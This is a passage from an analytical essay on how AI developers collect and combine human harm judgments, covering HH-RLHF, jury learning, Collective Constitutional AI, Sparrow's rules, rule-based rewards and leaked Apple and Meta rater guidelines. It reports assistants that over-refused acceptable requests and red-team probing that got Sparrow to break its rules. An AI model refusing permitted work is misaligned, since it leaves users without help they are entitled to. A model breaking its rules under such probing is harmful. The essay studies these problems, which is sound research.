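Coyne advises choosing the approach by the kind of question. Raters' independent judgments are useful evidence when there is a fact to find, including a fact about what a community believes. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks a company should either take responsibility for the decision or give raters real authority over it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic about methods based on raters' choices. They argue that when people reasonably disagree about morality, these methods neither provide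 good enough evidence that a controversial response is right nor make producing it politically legitimate.

### Who decides when nobody defines harm

Anthropic left its raters more freedom than OpenAI did, so the claim that this approach imposes less is partly right. But Anthropic still chose the raters, told them to look for the worse response, and decided to combine their answers into one score. These decisions affected whether its assistant would write the firm demand or refuse, even though none of them was specifically about blackmail or debt.

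*Constitutional AI* concedes that developers can't avoid choosing some set of principles for an AI system, even if they stay hidden. It also observes that publishing tens of thousands of labels does little to reveal what a model has learned from them, because nobody can summarise their combined effect. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral commitments to another part of the system, often where they are hard to see.

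A user whose assistant refused to write the firm demand would therefore have struggled to find out why. The raters had no rule requiring the refusal, and the researchers considered that kind of behaviour a fault.

### How researchers use the dataset now

Anthropic published the comparisons, and researchers still use them under the name HH-RLHF. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the dataset as one of the most widely used benchmarks in alignment research. *Suan* (2026) uses 50,000 of the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs for direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. *DEFT* (2026) uses the dataset for its main experiments, including a version that adds ChatGPT responses so that each prompt has three responses to rank. These are research experiments, so they don't show that companies train their current assistants on Anthropic's 2022 labels.

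Some of this work obscures which question the raters answered. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the two tasks separately but, for some experiments, combines 35,908 harmlessness examples and 34,873 helpfulness examples into one training set. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the "chosen" response in each pair as the one that raters judged "more helpful and less harmful", but each rater answered only one of those questions. In the harmlessness data, the chosen response is the one that the rater did not mark as more harmful, so it can be the milder of two blackmail notes.

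## The view that raters should stand in for the public

People who disagree about whether an assistant should write the firm demand or refuse may never settle the question by argument. They could still agree on a fair way to decide it, much as voters accept an election their candidate lost. On this view, a company should recruit raters who can stand in for the public and treat their choices as binding.

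### Why it matters who decides

Suppose a company writes a wise rule that allows the firm demand. A user who disagrees can still ask why a private company's opinion should settle the matter for everyone. Replying that the rule is correct will mostly convince people who already agreed. But if the company can say that a fair sample of the people affected chose the rule, the user has some reason to accept it while still thinking it mistaken.

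The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) builds on this argument and adds that people may accept the outcome of a fair process even if they disagree with the principles it produces.

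A single hired rater can't provide this kind of legitimacy, because being paid to compare responses doesn't give anyone the right to decide for other people. Coyne draws on philosophers who would select political representatives by lot. Few people would accept one randomly chosen stranger as an authority over them, but a large group that resembles the population is easier to accept. The group's power would still have limits. For example, its verdict on what is harmful would have to be reasonable.

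If a company selects raters who agree with it, they no longer represent anyone else. Suppose half the public prefers the refusal and half prefers the firm demand. A company that rejects every candidate who picks the refusal in a screening test will end up with a unanimous panel that only repeats the company's opinion. Coyne thinks a company also destroys raters' independence by training them on the designers' worked examples and overruling them when they diverge. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT made sense for a company that wanted its own judgment applied, but it would disqualify those raters as representatives of the public. A company could still remove people who click at random, because that tests their attention, not their opinions.

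### How the same votes can produce different labels

Even a perfectly representative panel doesn't settle what the reward model should learn. Suppose 100 people judge which is less harmful: B, the refusal with a lecture, or C, the firm demand. Debt collectors have pursued 20 of them, and only 2 of those 20 choose C, because the others remember how such messages felt. Of the remaining 80, 64 choose C because they think the lecture insults someone with a fair claim.

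| Rule | Calculation | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 of 100 people choose C | C is less harmful |
| Share of votes | 66 ÷ 100 | A 0.66 probability of choosing C |
| Equal weight for each group | (80% + 10%) ÷ 2 | A 0.45 probability of choosing C |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the second label corresponds to a score for C about 0.7 above B's, and the third to a score 0.2 below it. Training therefore favours the firm demand under the first two rules and the refusal under the third, although the votes are the same. The third rule also requires someone to decide that experience of debt is the relevant division. If the company had split the panel by age instead, and the age groups had voted alike, the label would have stayed at 0.66.

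### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave developers a way to make this choice openly. They worked on classifiers that detect toxic comments, not on chat assistants. Their dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, and five raters from a pool of 17,280 scored each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

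A standard classifier learns one answer for each comment. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The model uses the comment's text and the rater's other scores and demographic details. The developer then allocates the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights.

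The predictions missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, so the standard classifier had represented them especially badly.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the original raters, who were 74% White. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts, and the reversals tended to involve comments that raters already disagreed about.

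Coyne classifies jury learning as raters exercising authority, but it seems closer to a tool for the developer's own judgment. The developer chooses the jurors and can replace them after seeing the verdicts. The system only predicts what the jurors would have said about a new comment, so they don't vote on it or discuss it. The moderators who chose juries also didn't try to copy the population. Ten of them gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted, which may be a better way to recognise abuse but depends on the moderators' view of whose experience matters.

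Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fill a jury with racists, and that a platform could use juries to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend that organisations disclose the make-up of their juries and let outsiders test alternatives. That would help outsiders criticise a jury, but the organisation would still choose it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to vote on general principles instead of comparing responses. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow them to match it by race. They also left out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data.

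The participants used Polis, an online voting platform, to agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

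Huang and colleagues selected statements by their support across two groups of participants rather than by simple majority. They used Polis's method to sort participants into the groups by voting pattern, then multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with each statement. A statement with 95% support in both groups scores about 0.90, while one with 95% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. The cutoff was 0.723, so even 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have fallen just short. The researchers chose that number to get 95 distinct ideas, not for a moral reason. Anthropic's own list of principles for Claude contained 95, and they thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training.

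The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote the results as 75 instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model then used these instructions to compare responses, a form of AI feedback. The researchers trained a second assistant the same way on Anthropic's principles. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

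The assistant trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It did about as well in language and mathematics, and human raters found the two about equally helpful and harmless. This is good evidence that a company can use public principles without making its assistant noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence that the assistant did what the public wanted, because the researchers did not directly measure how well it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) also describes that question as not yet investigated.

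The public's list included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the assistant trained on that list refused, while the other assistant wrote one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may not have meant that it should refuse to write horror stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of behaviour, so that they can see what a principle might lead to.

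The scoring rule also removed the most divisive statements. A statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare were both left off the list because the two groups disagreed about them. The project found considerable common ground, but it produced no public decision on questions like these, where the argument for letting the public decide is strongest. The researchers also left the model to weigh the principles against one another. The list favours both the most helpful responses and the least threatening ones, which doesn't settle whether the model should write the firm demand.

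### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* avoids some of this vagueness by using specific prompts. It compared people's rankings of responses to these prompts with the Model Spec. OpenAI used a model to write responses that reflected a range of opinions. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good answer.

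Where the rankings differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In an automated process, a model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, then used a model to check them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals alongside safety, product plans and practical limits. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

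One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" if it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that condition and, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns.

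LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the assistant to produce more tailored political content, but the company thought the risk of large-scale political targeting was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

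OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its caution about political targeting. Participants had judged individual prompts, and someone who sees no harm in one tailored message might object to a million of them. But the company could have asked participants about messages on that scale before deciding. Because OpenAI kept the final decision, it treated the participants' rankings as evidence of public opinion and gave those rankings no authority in Coyne's sense.

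OpenAI researchers later released the criteria that participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a full version, in which criteria can conflict, and a shorter one with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold the manager. The summary includes neither, but tells the assistant to challenge the stereotype and warn about the legal risks. It omits the question of whether the assistant should also express moral disapproval, much as it omits the question of whether to lecture someone about blackmail.

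Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted people's choices between new responses. The scores matched an individual's choice a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's combined ordering about 75% of the time. A company could therefore follow the combined ordering fairly well and still disappoint many of the people in the crowd.

OpenAI still holds to the idea. In the Model Spec, it commits to the principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to achieve this. A company could honour this principle by consulting people widely, without ever letting a panel overrule its decisions.

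### Objections to treating raters as representatives

Voters can remove a politician, but nobody outside the company can choose or dismiss its raters. Defenders can answer that citizens don't choose jurors either, and that paying jurors doesn't make their verdicts illegitimate. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. In that comparison, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because jurors are randomly selected.

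This answer depends on selecting participants fairly, which the existing projects haven't done. Anthropic's sample excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their participants expressed the will of the US public, let alone of people elsewhere. Even an imperfect sample probably gives a better picture of public opinion than a small team of researchers can. But someone who had no chance of being selected can reasonably ask why the result should bind them.

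Another objection is that the company still frames the question, as Anthropic did even when it left harm undefined. Polis reduces this problem by letting participants write statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied only 21 statements to start the process, and they thought these were unlikely to have changed the result much. A company could go further by letting the panel choose its own topics. It could also publish in advance the few grounds on which it would overrule a decision, such as a legal duty, so that it would be harder to invent a reason after seeing a result it disliked.

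The hardest objection to answer is that a majority can be wrong about harm to a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because the method multiplies the two groups' support, which lets either group block a statement. But it protects only the groups that appear in the voting patterns. Suppose debt collectors have pursued 5% of the people in each group. If all of those people oppose a principle and everyone else supports it, the principle still scores about 0.90 and easily makes the list.

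Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. This does little for a group that loses whenever the question is about harm to its own members. Giving the group's votes more weight would help, but enough extra weight would let it block any decision, and someone would still have to decide which groups deserve that power.

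It may be better to limit what the panel can decide, as constitutions limit what legislatures can do. A company could rule out responses that demean a protected group, for example, and let the panel choose between the refusal and the firm demand. The company would still have to set those limits, but the public would have the final say on the remaining questions.

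## The view that raters should report broken rules, not moral preferences

Limits of this kind are rules, and someone has to check whether responses break them. On the fourth view, a company should ask its raters only to report broken rules, and whoever wrote the rules would be responsible for the moral judgments in them.

### Why ask about rules

A rater who is asked "does this response threaten anyone?" only has to look for a threat, which is simpler than weighing the several considerations that decide which response to the flatmate request is morally better. The answer is also easier to check. Someone who finds a threat in response A can point to the sentence about the boss, and a colleague can read it. If two raters disagree about "pay by Friday or I'll go to the small claims court", the company can see what caused the disagreement and add an exception for lawful steps. It would not learn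 the cause from a disagreement about whether B is better than C.

Having a separate label for each rule also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a company later decides that its rule against insults was too strict, it can drop the labels for that rule and keep the rest. It can't do the same with a set of harmlessness comparisons, because nobody recorded which choices depended on an insult.

### LaMDA's safety objectives

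Google used an early version of this approach for LaMDA, a family of chat models. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) listed rules that the model's responses should never violate. One group of rules covered risks of harm, including instructions for violence, explicit sexual descriptions and financial advice. A second covered unjust treatment, such as slurs or claims that a group is inferior. A third covered misinformation and divisive opinions, including support for a political party. The researchers wrote the list for US society and called it illustrative.

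Raters held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke it. Three other raters then judged whether each response violated each safety objective, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A response passed only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective, so two "maybe" answers on the same objective were enough to fail it. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these results. When talking to a user, it generated several candidate responses, discarded those with poor predicted safety and picked the best of the rest.

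Much of what the raters reported was lost, because a gratuitous obscenity and an incitement to violence both scored 0. Thoppilan and colleagues called this a key limitation, since it left little room to weight some objectives more heavily than others. Their list also has no item for threats or blackmail as such. A rater could probably have failed response A under an item about harmful personal information, but would have had to search the list for that item.

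### How Sparrow separated rules from preferences

DeepMind kept raters' answers about each rule separate when it built Sparrow, an assistant that answered questions using web searches. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave it 23 rules in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They based the harm rules on existing research and consulted an in-house legal expert about medical, legal and financial advice. Each rule was short enough for a rater to apply without reading the others.

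| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes | No stereotypes; no microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias) |
| Hate and harassment | No threats; no sexual aggression; no attacks on someone's identity; no insults; no other hateful or harassing language |
| Posing as a person | No claim to have a body; no building a relationship with the user; no claim to have feelings, opinions or religious beliefs; no human identity or life history |
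| Misinformation | Say only plausible things; no unsupported assumptions about the user; no claim to act in the real world; no medical advice; no specific legal advice; no financial advice; no endorsing conspiracy theories |
| Helpfulness | Make sense; stay on topic; address the user's queries; avoid needless repetition |
| General harm | No statements that could be considered harmful |

Raters had two tasks. In one, they chose the best of several responses, much as OpenAI's raters did. In the other, called adversarial probing, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 conversations this way.

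The Sparrow researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data. The preference model scored responses by how much raters would like them. The rule model took a conversation and one rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. For reinforcement learning, the researchers put the outputs on a common scale, added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, and deducted points for length and faulty formatting.

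The best-performing version also produced eight candidate responses each time and chose the one with the highest combined score:

score = σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here, σ is the logistic function, r is the response's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule i.

The second part is a kind of average, so one broken rule may count for less than one would expect. Suppose the formula covers all 23 rules, and the rule model gives response A a probability of 0.01 of following the rule against threats and a probability of 1 of following each of the others. The rule part is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If C breaks no rules and has an average preference score, its total is 0.5. If A's preference score is 1 point higher, its total is 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.60, so the blackmail note scores higher than C.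 These scores are invented, but they show that a high preference score could outweigh a clear violation.

The combination worked fairly well. When raters tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This figure covers 18 of the rules, excluding helpfulness and general harm, and relies on each rater's own judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. Sparrow broke most rules less often than earlier versions, but it did not improve on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on some rules to protect raters from upsetting material. They had 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, but only 517 for the rule against threats.

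Preferences alone would not have produced this result. Models trained only to please raters became more popular and broke the rules more often.

### Whether rules make raters more consistent

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules are easier to apply than a general one. Raters judged the same conversations against the specific harm rules and against the general harm rule. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether Sparrow had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule, so the intervals are close but do not overlap. Raters were more consistent with the specific rules, but they still disagreed a good deal, particularly about subtle matters such as microaggressions.

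The clearer questions also produced better training data. Glaese and colleagues compared a model trained to judge each rule separately with one trained only to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the model with separate rules gave the first a higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other model. With half the training data, it still did so 81% of the time. Needing less data is useful because collecting it exposes people to abuse.

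Naming a rule also helped raters find problems they would otherwise have missed. Raters looking for harm in general rarely tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though their instructions listed it.

These results support the practical case for rules, but they are weaker evidence that the rules describe harm correctly. Two people can agree that a response contains financial advice even if both think the advice is harmless.

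### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI divided its rules into even smaller questions and had a model do most of the judging. Its researchers had found human safety labels hard to get right. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who compared responses to users talking about self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

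In another case, an assistant trained on raters' labels refused every acceptable request in the researchers' test set. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied responses but had not told them how often to include a needless refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the acceptable requests came with one, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of that data, but they were enough to cause the excessive refusals. The problem came from turning a policy into a set of comparisons that left part of it out, so the raters' moral judgment may have been sound.

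Mu and colleagues' alternative, called rule-based rewards, starts from a harm policy. Their example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and tells the assistant whether to comply with a request, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy. The researchers split it into propositions, which are small statements that are true or false of a response. One is that the response contains a short apology. Another is that it criticises the user's request or values. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum enters the reward:

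total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The first term, r, comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. Each φ is a probability based on one or more propositions, weighted by its w. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of different quality to each request, ranked them by the policy, and looked for weights that put each better response at least 1 point above each worse one. People labelled very little of this data. The researchers judged 518 responses and used them to refine the grading model's instructions.

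Suppose this policy treats the flatmate request as a request for criminal advice, which calls for a brief refusal. The grader would mark B down for its lecture, which is an improvement on harmlessness comparisons that rewarded any refusal. But C, a message to the flatmate about the debt, answers part of the request, so it would probably rank above the threat but below a plain "I can't help with that". The grader could answer every small question correctly and still steer the assistant away from what may be the best response, because the policy writers had not thought of a lawful alternative. They could fix this by changing the policy, without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

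Mu and colleagues compared three assistants. For the human-feedback version, they used the corrected comparisons, from experienced raters with detailed instructions. Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the responses without knowing which assistant had written them:

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
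| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and gives them equal weight. Rule-based rewards scored clearly higher, mainly because the assistant trained on human feedback refused about 15% of acceptable requests. But that assistant also produced no disallowed content in this test. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, about 4% of the rule-based assistant's responses were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human feedback. A company that thinks one set of instructions for a poison is worse than a hundred needless refusals could reasonably prefer the assistant trained on human feedback, so choosing F1 is also a moral judgment, even though it looks like a technical one.

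### From rules to rubrics

Researchers now often call such lists rubrics and write a new one for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging responses to a given prompt and warns that ambiguous wording affects training.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents, which are models that act through tools such as web searches. A model writes yes-or-no criteria for each task, covering the agent's choice of tools, what it enters into them, its final response and its helpfulness. Ordinary code checks almost all of these criteria. Some are non-negotiable, and an agent that breaks one receives a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. This reduces the problem in Sparrow's formula, where good marks on other rules could dilute a serious violation.

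On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method cut the average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%. A coarser set of rules, which mainly rewarded refusing harmful tasks, cut it to 24.2%. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the scores were much closer, at 24.8% with the finer rules and 26.4% with the coarser ones, so the benefit of finer rules seems to depend a lot on the model.

A rubric can also state what a rule doesn't forbid. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model to write rubrics for testing, not training, assistants. The rubrics list exemptions for each possible harm, such as objective discussion of a concept. For the flatmate request, a rubric could forbid threats to reveal private information but exempt warnings about legal action, so raters would know in advance how to judge the small claims example.

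Li and colleagues had people label 236 responses and measured how often a model's verdicts matched theirs. The model agreed with people 95.3% of the time when it had a rubric for the specific prompt and 87.3% of the time when it had a generic safety instruction, a difference of 19 responses. With a detailed policy on the type of harm but no rubric, it did no better than with the generic instruction, agreeing 86.9% of the time. In this small test, the benefit came from working out what the rule meant for the particular request, which a person or a model has to do before the response becomes easy to judge.

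### Whether a rule question is morally neutral

"Threatening" and "insulting" are what philosophers call thick concepts, terms that describe something and evaluate it at once. A rater who decides that the small claims message is not a threat may be relying on a belief that creditors are entitled to go to court. This weakens the appeal of the view, which depends partly on the idea that raters only report facts.

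Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people answer a question about features the same way they answer a question about a rule. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited participants through Mechanical Turk.

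One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without knowing there was a rule. If a participant reported any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that participant. The other group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged each item. If people apply rules by finding the facts and then drawing the logical conclusion, the number of violations should have been about the same in both groups.

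Participants who knew about the rule found fewer violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. These participants were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 underlying features. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, rising to 63% for the meals that people found hardest to agree on.

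To check whether the second group simply had a better idea of the setting, the researchers told a third group the purpose, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's answers also differed from those of the people who judged violations.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake, but saying that its owner broke the rules could harm someone. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, raters who judge violations also make a moral judgment about how sure they should be before they condemn something.

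The difference also affected models. Those trained on feature labels predicted people's verdicts about violations less accurately and found too many violations. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

This is good evidence that the wording of a rule question affects the answer, but it may apply less strongly to chat assistants. Forum comments are the closest of the four settings to assistant responses, and their gap was among the smallest. Raters may also be less lenient towards a machine than towards a dog owner. The result still matters for how companies design their questions. LaMDA's and Sparrow's raters judged violations directly, while OpenAI's propositions describe features and a formula determines the verdict. Neither approach is obviously neutral, but if the finding extends to chat, a company that asks raters whether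 the small claims message "contains a threat" will get more yes answers than one that asks whether it breaks the rule against threats.

### Harms that no rule foresaw

Suppose the user drops the threat and asks for a polite note to the flatmate's boss, expressing concern about the flatmate's drug addiction. The note doesn't threaten or insult anyone, but the flatmate could lose her job because of it. None of Sparrow's specific rules clearly forbids it. Glaese and colleagues had left out doxing, which means publishing someone's private details, because they were unsure how to write a rule for it. So a list of rules is most likely to omit the harms that are hardest to define.

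Both teams knew that their lists of rules were incomplete. Thoppilan and colleagues thought it impossible to write rules for every safety concern, and Glaese and colleagues thought theirs needed much more work before anyone used them in a real product. When raters probed Sparrow's underlying model for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations, or about 3%, revealed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. This count includes only the harms that these raters thought of.

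A company can add a catch-all rule. Sparrow had a general harm rule and another for hateful language that the other rules missed, and LaMDA's instructions counted anything "otherwise undesirable" as unsafe. A rater could use such a rule to report the note to the boss. But a catch-all brings back the open-ended question that the rules were meant to replace, along with the lower rater agreement that Glaese and colleagues measured. Their suggestion to use the general rule to discover new harms and then write specific rules against them seems better, although those rules would come too late for the first people harmed.

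Glaese and colleagues thought a person could keep only a handful of rules in mind, so they gave raters at most five for each conversation. A grading model can check many more, which helps explain why rule checking has moved from raters to models.

Some harms appear only across many responses. An assistant might write firm demands for men and politely refuse women who ask for the same thing, without breaking a rule in any one conversation. Training made a related problem worse in Sparrow, even though it had a rule against stereotypes. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype. Adding more rules about individual responses would not reveal a pattern like this.

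### When rules conflict

Response A to the flatmate request breaks Sparrow's rule against threats. B arguably breaks the rule that the assistant must address the user's query, and C may break the rule against specific legal advice if it explains how to bring a small claim. A rater who checks one rule at a time can report each of these problems correctly without having to say which matters most.

Whoever combines the raters' answers decides how to prioritize the rules, and the raters have no say. Sparrow's formula for choosing between candidates gives all rules equal weight, so an unhelpful answer is penalized as much as a threat that the rule model detects with the same confidence. OpenAI's weights come from the researchers' ranking of responses, which is based on the policy. The advantage, as Glaese and colleagues point out, is that a company can change the weights after collecting the data.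 The company could also publish the weights, which would let critics object, for example, that the assistant treats an unanswered question as seriously as blackmail.

Often the rules won't determine which response the assistant should give. If B and C both pass, choosing between them requires some other basis. DeepMind used the choices of its preference raters for this, and OpenAI kept a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness alongside its rules.

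## Open-ended harm questions against detailed harm policies

When two responses both follow the rules, raters still need a way to decide which is better. A company can leave this to the raters' own judgment, as Anthropic largely did, or give them detailed written criteria. The instructions that have become public range from one question to more than 200 pages. Longer instructions can make raters more consistent and can also change which response a rater picks.

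### From one question to 200 pages

The shortest kind of instruction is a question without a definition. For an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked some raters whether they personally felt that a social media post was hateful, and told them to ignore what others might think. Each rater had to decide what "hateful" meant and how to label borderline posts.

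Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, had people compare 1,000 pairs of model responses to check whether automatic methods of judging harm matched human choices. Their guidelines fit on one page and define the more harmless response as the one less likely to cause physical, emotional, psychological or social harm to anyone involved. Raters also considered whether a response suggested peaceful and legal solutions, respected people's dignity and privacy, promoted constructive outcomes, offered emotional support and avoided stereotypes. They chose the response that violated these five points least and gave a brief reason. The guidelines don't rank the points or include a procedure for ties.

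One of the comparisons concerned sneaking food into a cinema. The first response mentioned that some cinemas allow outside food, but also suggested looking for unattended concession stands. The second advised hiding snacks in a large bag. The person judging the pair chose the first response, and GPT-4 chose the second. The guidelines favour legal solutions, but they don't cover responses that combine a legal suggestion with something close to theft. Liu and colleagues thought that most of the disagreements they listed were very difficult or impossible to judge.

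Apple's manual for raters, *Preference Ranking*, is about 170 pages long. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked copy of the version from January 2025. Raters first assess the user's request, then score each response alone, and only then compare responses. The manual has eight categories of harm:

- intolerance, such as hate speech
- vulgar or sexually explicit content
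- extreme harm, such as encouraging suicide
- psychological danger, including emotional manipulation
- illegal or unethical guidance
- disinformation
- risks to privacy or data
- anything about Apple's brand, news, people or products

Raters can mark a borderline response "Maybe Harmful", a label that requires them to judge the context. If a response is even slightly harmful, the rating software blocks the top satisfaction score. When raters compare responses, truthfulness and harmlessness take priority over everything else, and two equally good or bad responses can be marked "Same". Apple suggests that raters consider which response they would rather receive if they had made the request. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters similar advice. Apple's manual is much longer but still leaves some decisions to personal preference. Apple had not replied to Search Engine Land's request for comment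 when the article was published.

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, relies heavily on worked examples. Reuters obtained the document, and its August 2025 report appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the report, told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that a typical entry gives a prompt, an acceptable answer and an explanation of why the answer is acceptable. Meta's staff and the contractors who train its models consulted these entries.

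Many of the entries draw a line between similar outputs. If a user asks for an image of a man disembowelling a woman, Meta's assistant may show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her. It may not use hate speech, but an exception allows it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". It may also write an article with a false claim about a living person's health, as long as it adds that the claim is untrue. The document warns that acceptable answers are not necessarily ideal or even preferable. It can therefore settle a comparison between an acceptable response and an unacceptable one, but not between two acceptable ones.

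The standards also allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to share the new version and had no comment on the example about race. Another spokesperson later admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

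### How the instructions change the choice

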